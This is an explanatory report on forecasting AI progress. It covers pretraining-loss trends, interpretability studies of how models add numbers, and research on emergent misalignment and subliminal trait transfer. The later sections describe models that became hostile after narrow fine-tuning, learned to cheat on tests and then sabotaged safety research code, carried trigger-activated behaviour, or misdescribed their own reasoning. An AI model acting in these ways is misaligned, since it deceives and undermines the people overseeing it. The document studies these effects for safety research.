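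The best demonstration tested Delphi, a family of language models, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and used it to predict the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and adding models trained with a hundred times as many operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

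Across several families of models and two much harder tests, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws. This is the strongest evidence so far that some seemingly sudden skills are predictable. But the large models already existed when the method was tested, and the main comparison left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so this was a weak test of how often the method would predict a skill that does not appear.

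The method also needs an existing test, and either worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. Neither source of hints is available for a problem that no person or machine has solved. Hints can help predict when models will catch up with people on a known kind of problem, but they are much less useful for predicting abilities beyond what people can do.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

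Developers have usually had more success in predicting pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues give the most widely used scaling law for it:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to past models. The loss cannot fall below *E* no matter how large *N* and *D* become, because some text is impossible to predict. The law implies diminishing returns. If steady growth in computing power removes 10% of the avoidable loss each year, an avoidable loss of 0.50 falls by 0.05 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.04 in the third.

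Companies rarely publish these measurements for their best models, but Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He describes a language model as a compressor of data, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding progress in AI. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own collection that it had kept out of their training.

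According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are averages per token and use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model. Nobody in 2022 could have predicted from this modest-sounding increase that the model with the lower loss would be able to do research mathematics.

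In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss, one before and one after a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling law, progress should have slowed if computing power increased steadily.

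A scaling law describes one way of training models, and better methods change its constants. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pre-training is still producing gains.

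gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, ordinary improvements had built up and arrived at once. The commenter does not claim to be certain, but the timing fits, and the steep line covers only about nine months.

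### What the break does to forecasts

A forecast based on the old trend in early 2026 would have been badly wrong within months. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from a loss of 0.76 would take 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old rate, but about five or six months at the new one.

Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast. If gw is right, the recent rate includes a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the two fitted lines fall by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate. At that rate, the same improvement would take between one and two years. Progress could be faster than any of these rates if AI systems are now helping to find better training methods, and Pachocki expects them to do more of this. The old trend was not very smooth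 either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by 0.08, more than three years' worth of progress at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released them within about a year of each other.

The date when models reach a certain loss also doesn't determine when they gain a certain skill. Equal loss implies equal capabilities only for models trained on the same data, and OpenAI's data have presumably changed since 2022. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists other weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the unknown minimum loss. It adds that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would have a needlessly high loss on ordinary text because it would fail to predict every word containing that letter.

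Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stage of training, when developers reward successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but notes that the later stage doesn't affect it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from later training.

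The trend in capabilities had already changed once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Models trained to reason step by step before answering arrived at roughly the same time. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling at its old, slow rate, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

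## How language models add numbers internally

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts, but doesn't show how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's method from its weights and internal activity. Addition suits this work because the right answers and the method taught in school are well known, so researchers can easily recognise when a network uses a different method.

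### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that learned to add numbers on a loop. On a clock, nine hours after 7 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because the count restarts after 12. Their loop had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 is 13 more than 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or order, and trained on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

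The network learned to represent numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 is at 270. Adding them gives 480 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 120, and 120 degrees is 4 o'clock.

A network has no dial to turn, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine and combine two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*

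sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* · cos *y* + cos *x* · sin *y*

For 7 o'clock, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 9 o'clock, they are 0 and −1. The formulas give −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 4 would score 1, 5 would score 0.87 and 10, on the opposite side, would score −1. With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are about 3.2 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores from five dials. Moving to the next number turns the dials by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 3.2 degrees respectively. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

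Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Without the five dials, the network did no better than chance. When they kept the dials and deleted the other 95% of the possible frequencies, it did slightly better than it had with nothing deleted. The method meets one of the two conditions for an alien method, because people do not normally add this way. It does not meet the other, because anyone who remembers some trigonometry can check each step.

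The network also seemed to acquire its skill suddenly. It soon memorised the sums it had seen but failed on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on them rose to almost 100%. Once Nanda and colleagues knew about the dials, they could measure how well the network would do with only the dials and how well without them. Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The rotation method had been forming gradually, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers that interfered with it. These measures could have given warning of the jump, but only to someone who already knew which method to look for.

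### Tracing 36 + 59

Commercial language models are much larger and learn addition along with everything else. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, calculates 36 + 59. The researchers found that the model uses several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which makes about 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

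Like many people, Claude has memorised the addition table for single digits. When it adds larger numbers, it estimates the total and finds the last digit in parallel, rather than working from right to left and carrying a 1.

A companion paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how the researchers found these paths. Much of a language model's calculation takes place in neurons, simple units that each add up their inputs and produce a number. Since many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs, the researchers did not trace them directly:

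1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's neurons using 30 million substitute units, called features. Only about 235 features are active on a typical token, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9.
2. They ran the second network on "36+59=", copied Claude's attention patterns into it, and added correction terms wherever its output differed from Claude's.
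3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and discarded those that contributed little.
4. They labelled the remaining features by hand. For addition, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.
5. They returned to Claude itself, reversed the activity of a group of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the labels implied.

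In one such test, the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, and Claude answered 98. This fits the account well, because the size path still gave a number in the nineties, while the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should then have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

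The companion paper also explains why Claude needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose one feature recognised a sum of 5 by becoming active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which involve the same four contributions, so their combined total is also positive. At least one of the two totals must then be positive, and the feature would wrongly become active for a sum of 4 or 6. Recognising the sum therefore takes an intermediate step, such as a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Someone who knew only the network's layout could have worked out in advance that intermediate steps were needed, but not which ones training would produce.

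### Claude's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced how Claude computed the sum in this conversation and found the same paths as before, with no carrying.

The researchers attribute the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its method to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. Claude may have had no access to how it added, so the mismatch does not show that it was hiding anything.

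So a model asked how it solved a problem can describe a correct procedure that it did not follow. With addition this is harmless, because a user can check the answer. A mismatch between what a model says and what it does is more serious in a model such as Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project in a test, although it often said when asked separately that doing so would be harmful. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

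### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the method copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. When the researchers gave Claude a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the trace indicated that it chose option B because something had marked B as correct. The trace left out the interesting part, which was how Claude knew that the war ended in 1945. The second network is also an imperfect copy. Its error in reproducing the activity of Claude's neurons was about 22%, and when the researchers altered both networks in the same way, the differences between them grew from layer to layer.

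A convincing explanation can also be an artefact of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Experiments on the original model, such as the one that changed 95 to 98, make such an artefact less likely but do not rule it out.

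### Helices and heuristics

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found dials in larger models too. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights, represent a number by its position on four dials and along a straight line. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves round a dial and along the line at the same time traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

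The same sum on these dials looks like this:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

On the dial for 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the model could confuse them if it reads the dial imprecisely. They are easier to distinguish on the dial for 10, where they are 36 degrees apart. The position along the line distinguishes 95 from 195, which share the same point on both dials.

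To test whether the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem such as 20 + 59, replaced its internal representation of 20 with the helix for 36, and measured how much the score for 95, the new sum, rose. Inserting the helix had 86% of the effect of inserting GPT-J's own representation of the same number. A smooth curve with as many terms had only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not work, which helps rule out a spurious result.

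The helix did less well on other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix had about 66% of the full effect, barely more than the smooth curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models may use some further structure for such tasks.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". On this view, individual neurons boost answers that fit simple patterns, such as falling within a certain range or ending in certain digits, and the model answers correctly when enough of them boost the right answer.

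The heuristic and dial accounts overlap. *Circuit Tracing* matches many of Claude's features to heuristics, but it also describes Claude's size and last-digit paths as roughly the low- and high-precision versions of the dial method. Some features fit only the heuristic account, such as those for numbers that begin with 9, because no combination of a few dials picks out these numbers neatly. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers.

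The disagreement matters for predicting mistakes. A model that follows one general procedure should be about equally reliable on similar sums, whereas a model with many separate rules may fail wherever it lacks the right one. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, but we can't tell from that figure alone which method it uses, because either missing rules or imprecise angles could cause errors.

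### Evidence for single-purpose neurons

Anthropic built its substitute features because most researchers thought neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be studied directly. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

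In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%. Many apparent mixtures make sense given how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

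Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report harder tests on a newer Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another AI model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than separating closely related topics. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

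Two studies from outside Goodfire support its view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations based on neurons need no more parts than those based on learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In their work for Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron that contributes the word "John" responds to both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

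This is good evidence that many of a network's parts are less alien than researchers had supposed, but a calculation may still involve too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 models could do without before their loss rose by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token. The largest needed only 21.5%, but it has so many more neurons that this was still about twenty times as many.

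Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them produce a decision.

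### Whether different models converge

Some researchers think that separately trained models will come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, what people learn from one model should help them predict the next. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported that learned features were largely universal across models. The helices in three language models also support this view, as does *Circuit Tracing*'s finding that a small 18-layer model adds in much the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

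Networks that learned addition on a loop give a more mixed result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks like Nanda's used three to eight frequencies, while networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the loop, which would be 56 for a loop of 113 numbers. Changing the training settings could also produce a different mechanism. The paper still argues that one abstract algorithm underlies these different solutions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation method to other operations, such as rearranging objects.

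*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses. Someone who had studied one such network could reasonably predict that another would use rotations, but would have to look inside it to find their frequencies.

Similar training data may also explain some of the convergence. Dials for 2, 5, 10 and 100 make sense for models that learned from people who write numbers in base ten. Nanda's network never saw a written digit, and its frequencies have no connection to base ten. A superintelligence that learned mostly from its own experiments might share fewer concepts with today's language models than those models share with one another.

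### From one skill to a whole system

The findings about addition did apply to some other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a list of scientific references, where Claude was about to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

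The researchers could predict the effect of this change because they understood the feature, but they discovered its use in references only by looking through text that activated it. They also don't know how Claude recognises that a reference, a table of astronomical measurements or a tax estimate calls for addition, and even a complete account of how it adds would not explain this.

Understanding how a model adds also helps little in predicting how it performs unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it often selects possible rhymes before starting a line and writes towards them, as a poet might. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Although they were specialists with access to the model's internal activity, they had expected it to improvise each line and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

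Studying every skill this way would be an enormous task, since *Circuit Tracing* found 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model alone. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where his team now concentrates on detecting and explaining unwanted behaviour.

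These narrower goals may not require a complete understanding of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. These uses mostly concern behaviour that already exists in a model people can examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability researchers also set out to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations and in models not yet built.

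## Training on insecure code that made models broadly hostile

In February 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that training a language model to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis, suggest crimes and claim that AI should enslave humans, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this spread from one narrow fault to many others "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means harmful behavior that a model's developers did not intend. The model could already write hostile answers, but few researchers expected training on insecure code to make it choose to do so.

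### The experiment and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone with access to the computer alter the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

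The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner and how to make money quickly. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The original model never gave hostile answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave hostile answers about half the time after the same training, while weaker OpenAI models rarely did.

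These rates apply to questions the researchers selected, so they don't show how often the model would be hostile in everyday use. Even on these questions, GPT-4o usually answered normally, and it could give a friendly answer to a question one time and a hostile answer to the same question the next.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become hostile.
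- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become hostile if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security.
- Models trained to obey harmful requests did obey them, but were not hostile in general. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

The class experiment is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters. An assistant that gives a beginner flawed code they didn't ask for is tricking them, which isn't the case when a teacher requests it.

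*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later showed that this control could also produce hostile answers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the class version and then worded the test questions like the teachers' requests. The model gave hostile answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so with the ordinary wording. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

### What researchers had expected

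The group found the effect by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers who had not seen the results to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Without the survey, it would be hard to know what people had expected. *On emergent misalignment* reports that several people on Twitter called the result obvious after reading it. One argued that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans answered by pointing to the survey.

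Evans told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the survey was "little" and that he knew of no earlier theory that had predicted the effect. The survey also measured how surprising respondents found the result, not whether they could have forecast it. But they were surprised even when shown the result, so they would probably have been unlikely to think of it themselves.

### Characters learned from text

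By June 2025, OpenAI had a plausible explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that other kinds of bad training data had the same effect as insecure code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science, but not after training on good advice about the same subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

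To find out what had changed inside the model, they broke its internal activity down into 2.1 million features, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Claude adds. They then searched for the features responsible:

1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 questions, and calculate how much more active each feature is after fine-tuning.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
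3. Artificially strengthen each of these in the original model and check whether its answers become hostile. Weaken the best candidates in the fine-tuned models and check whether the hostility subsides.
4. Interpret the features that pass by looking at the text that activates them most.

Ten features had the strongest effect. The most powerful, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The researchers could distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the change in the toxic persona feature alone.

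During pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of all sorts of people, including villains. When it is later trained on insecure code, it can fit that code more closely by strengthening a villainous character, who would be more likely to write such code. But the villain also has opinions about power, money and marriage, and these appear when a user asks about those subjects. Before answering, OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes wrote that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

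Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made four open-weight models misaligned. Strengthening single features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides better evidence that the relevant internal directions already existed, because it identifies them before any harmful fine-tuning.

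### Why a general trait may be easier to learn

A model could in principle have learned to write bad code while remaining pleasant otherwise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans suggests that this would be a very odd personality, which would hardly ever have appeared in the model's pretraining text. Generally malicious characters are much more common there.

Suppose the model could adopt one of three characters: a helpful one, a malicious one, or one that is helpful except when writing code. The insecure code makes the helpful character very unlikely, but the other two would both write it, so the examples don't favor either. If the malicious character was ten times as likely as the third before training, it is still ten times as likely after 6,000 examples.

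The OpenAI researchers found similar evidence when they used reinforcement learning (training by scoring a model's own attempts) to train o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though it received only a single number for each attempt. That is far too little information to describe a whole personality, so the model presumably already had that personality available.

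This argument is incomplete, because models can also learn narrow rules. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request, and those models were hostile only when the trigger was present. Evans says there is still no full explanation of why models usually learn the general trait instead.

### Smaller models and disputed rates

Small models can also become misaligned when trained on suitable data. According to Wang and colleagues' paper, Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. Evans thinks insecure code works less well on weak models because they may not understand what is wrong with it. It takes less expertise to see the danger in telling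 kayakers to leave their helmets at home.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) got similar results, with rates of 27% to 35% for the same three kinds of advice. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently minor properties of the training data had a large effect. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

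These results are hard to compare because the rate depends on the data, the model and the training settings, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. Many groups have reproduced the basic effect, but nobody has a formula that predicts how strong it will be.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, so Anthropic's researchers tried something closer to their normal training, in which a Claude model is scored on programming tasks. On some tasks, the model could get a high score by cheating. It learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users and cooperate with malicious actors. When the researchers let it work on a real safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

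In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to do so.

Something similar has happened by accident. AI companies keep internal models that answer every request, however dangerous, to measure what their systems can do. According to Evans, Anthropic's versions had some malicious tendencies that the company did not know about while using them.

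### Remedies

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on only about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which came from one borderline case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

Mixing good examples with the bad ones also helped. The model trained on code became mildly misaligned only when 75% of the examples were insecure, but with health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the data was bad, before any hostile answers appeared, so it could serve as an early warning.

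Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such remedies remove the misalignment or only make it harder to find. They asked the models the usual questions and versions that resembled the bad training data, such as ones that required the answer in a format used in Python code.

| Training of GPT-4o | Hostile answers to ordinary questions | Hostile answers to questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
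| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Almost 0% | 0.41% |

The last remedy works well even on the harder test. The other two would give a false sense of security to a company that tested its model only with ordinary questions, because it would probably never think to mention fishing.

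A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected. Jose and Stastny told their model that cheating was fine in this case, and it cheated without becoming more misaligned than models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from the technique.

The instruction used in inoculation can also become a trigger for what it was meant to prevent. Evans's group had trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that fitted Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and it began to identify as Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. When tested without the instruction, seven of their ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it.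 When tested with the instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Even telling them never to adopt an unexpected character sometimes led them to claim to be Hitler.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training earlier. Its models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping in time usually avoided misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping because their model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun to develop.

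Preparing a model before training it on bad data has worked poorly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pretraining, including one trained on extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after training on bad advice.

Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. They had good reason to expect this to work, because a short instruction had worked. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it.

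### Traits that pass through number sequences

In all these experiments, a person could at least see that the training data were odd. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a case where there was nothing to see, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. Instruct a model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, such as "845, 778, 982".
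3. Remove anything that refers to the animal.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the "student", on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model, a student model named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time. The preference transferred when both models came from the same original model, but not between, for example, a GPT model and a Llama model. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls, a Llama model should have been able to pick it up too, since both kinds of model learn from similar text.

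Evans attributes the effect to the models' common origin. Making a model favor owls also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce, because the same weights affect both. A student model that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by changing in the same direction, so it also comes to favor owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

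*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the network's internal activity. When the researchers shifted a teacher's activity in the direction that represents a love of cats, students trained on the teacher's numbers named cats about 20 times as often as usual. Removing the matching direction from a student eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. That would not obviously explain why Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting.

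A student model can also pick up a preference from a model that only scores its output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and a second model that favoured a certain animal scored them. The student's preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment.

Companies often train cheaper models on the output of better ones, so filtering out visibly bad examples may not stop an unwanted trait from spreading. Subliminal learning is also less humanlike than emergent misalignment. A person who grows fond of owls does not start choosing different numbers, and nobody could find the model's preference by reading the number sequences it generates.

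### Attempts to forecast misalignment

Researchers began in 2026 to test whether they could predict such effects from the training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, calculate the average internal activity that the data produce in an untrained copy of the model (one that has not had the fine-tuning), and add it to the model's activity while it answers a question:

new activity = *a* + α*h*

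Here *a* is the normal activity, *h* is the average for the data, and α sets the strength. The answer is a forecast of how the model will behave after fine-tuning.

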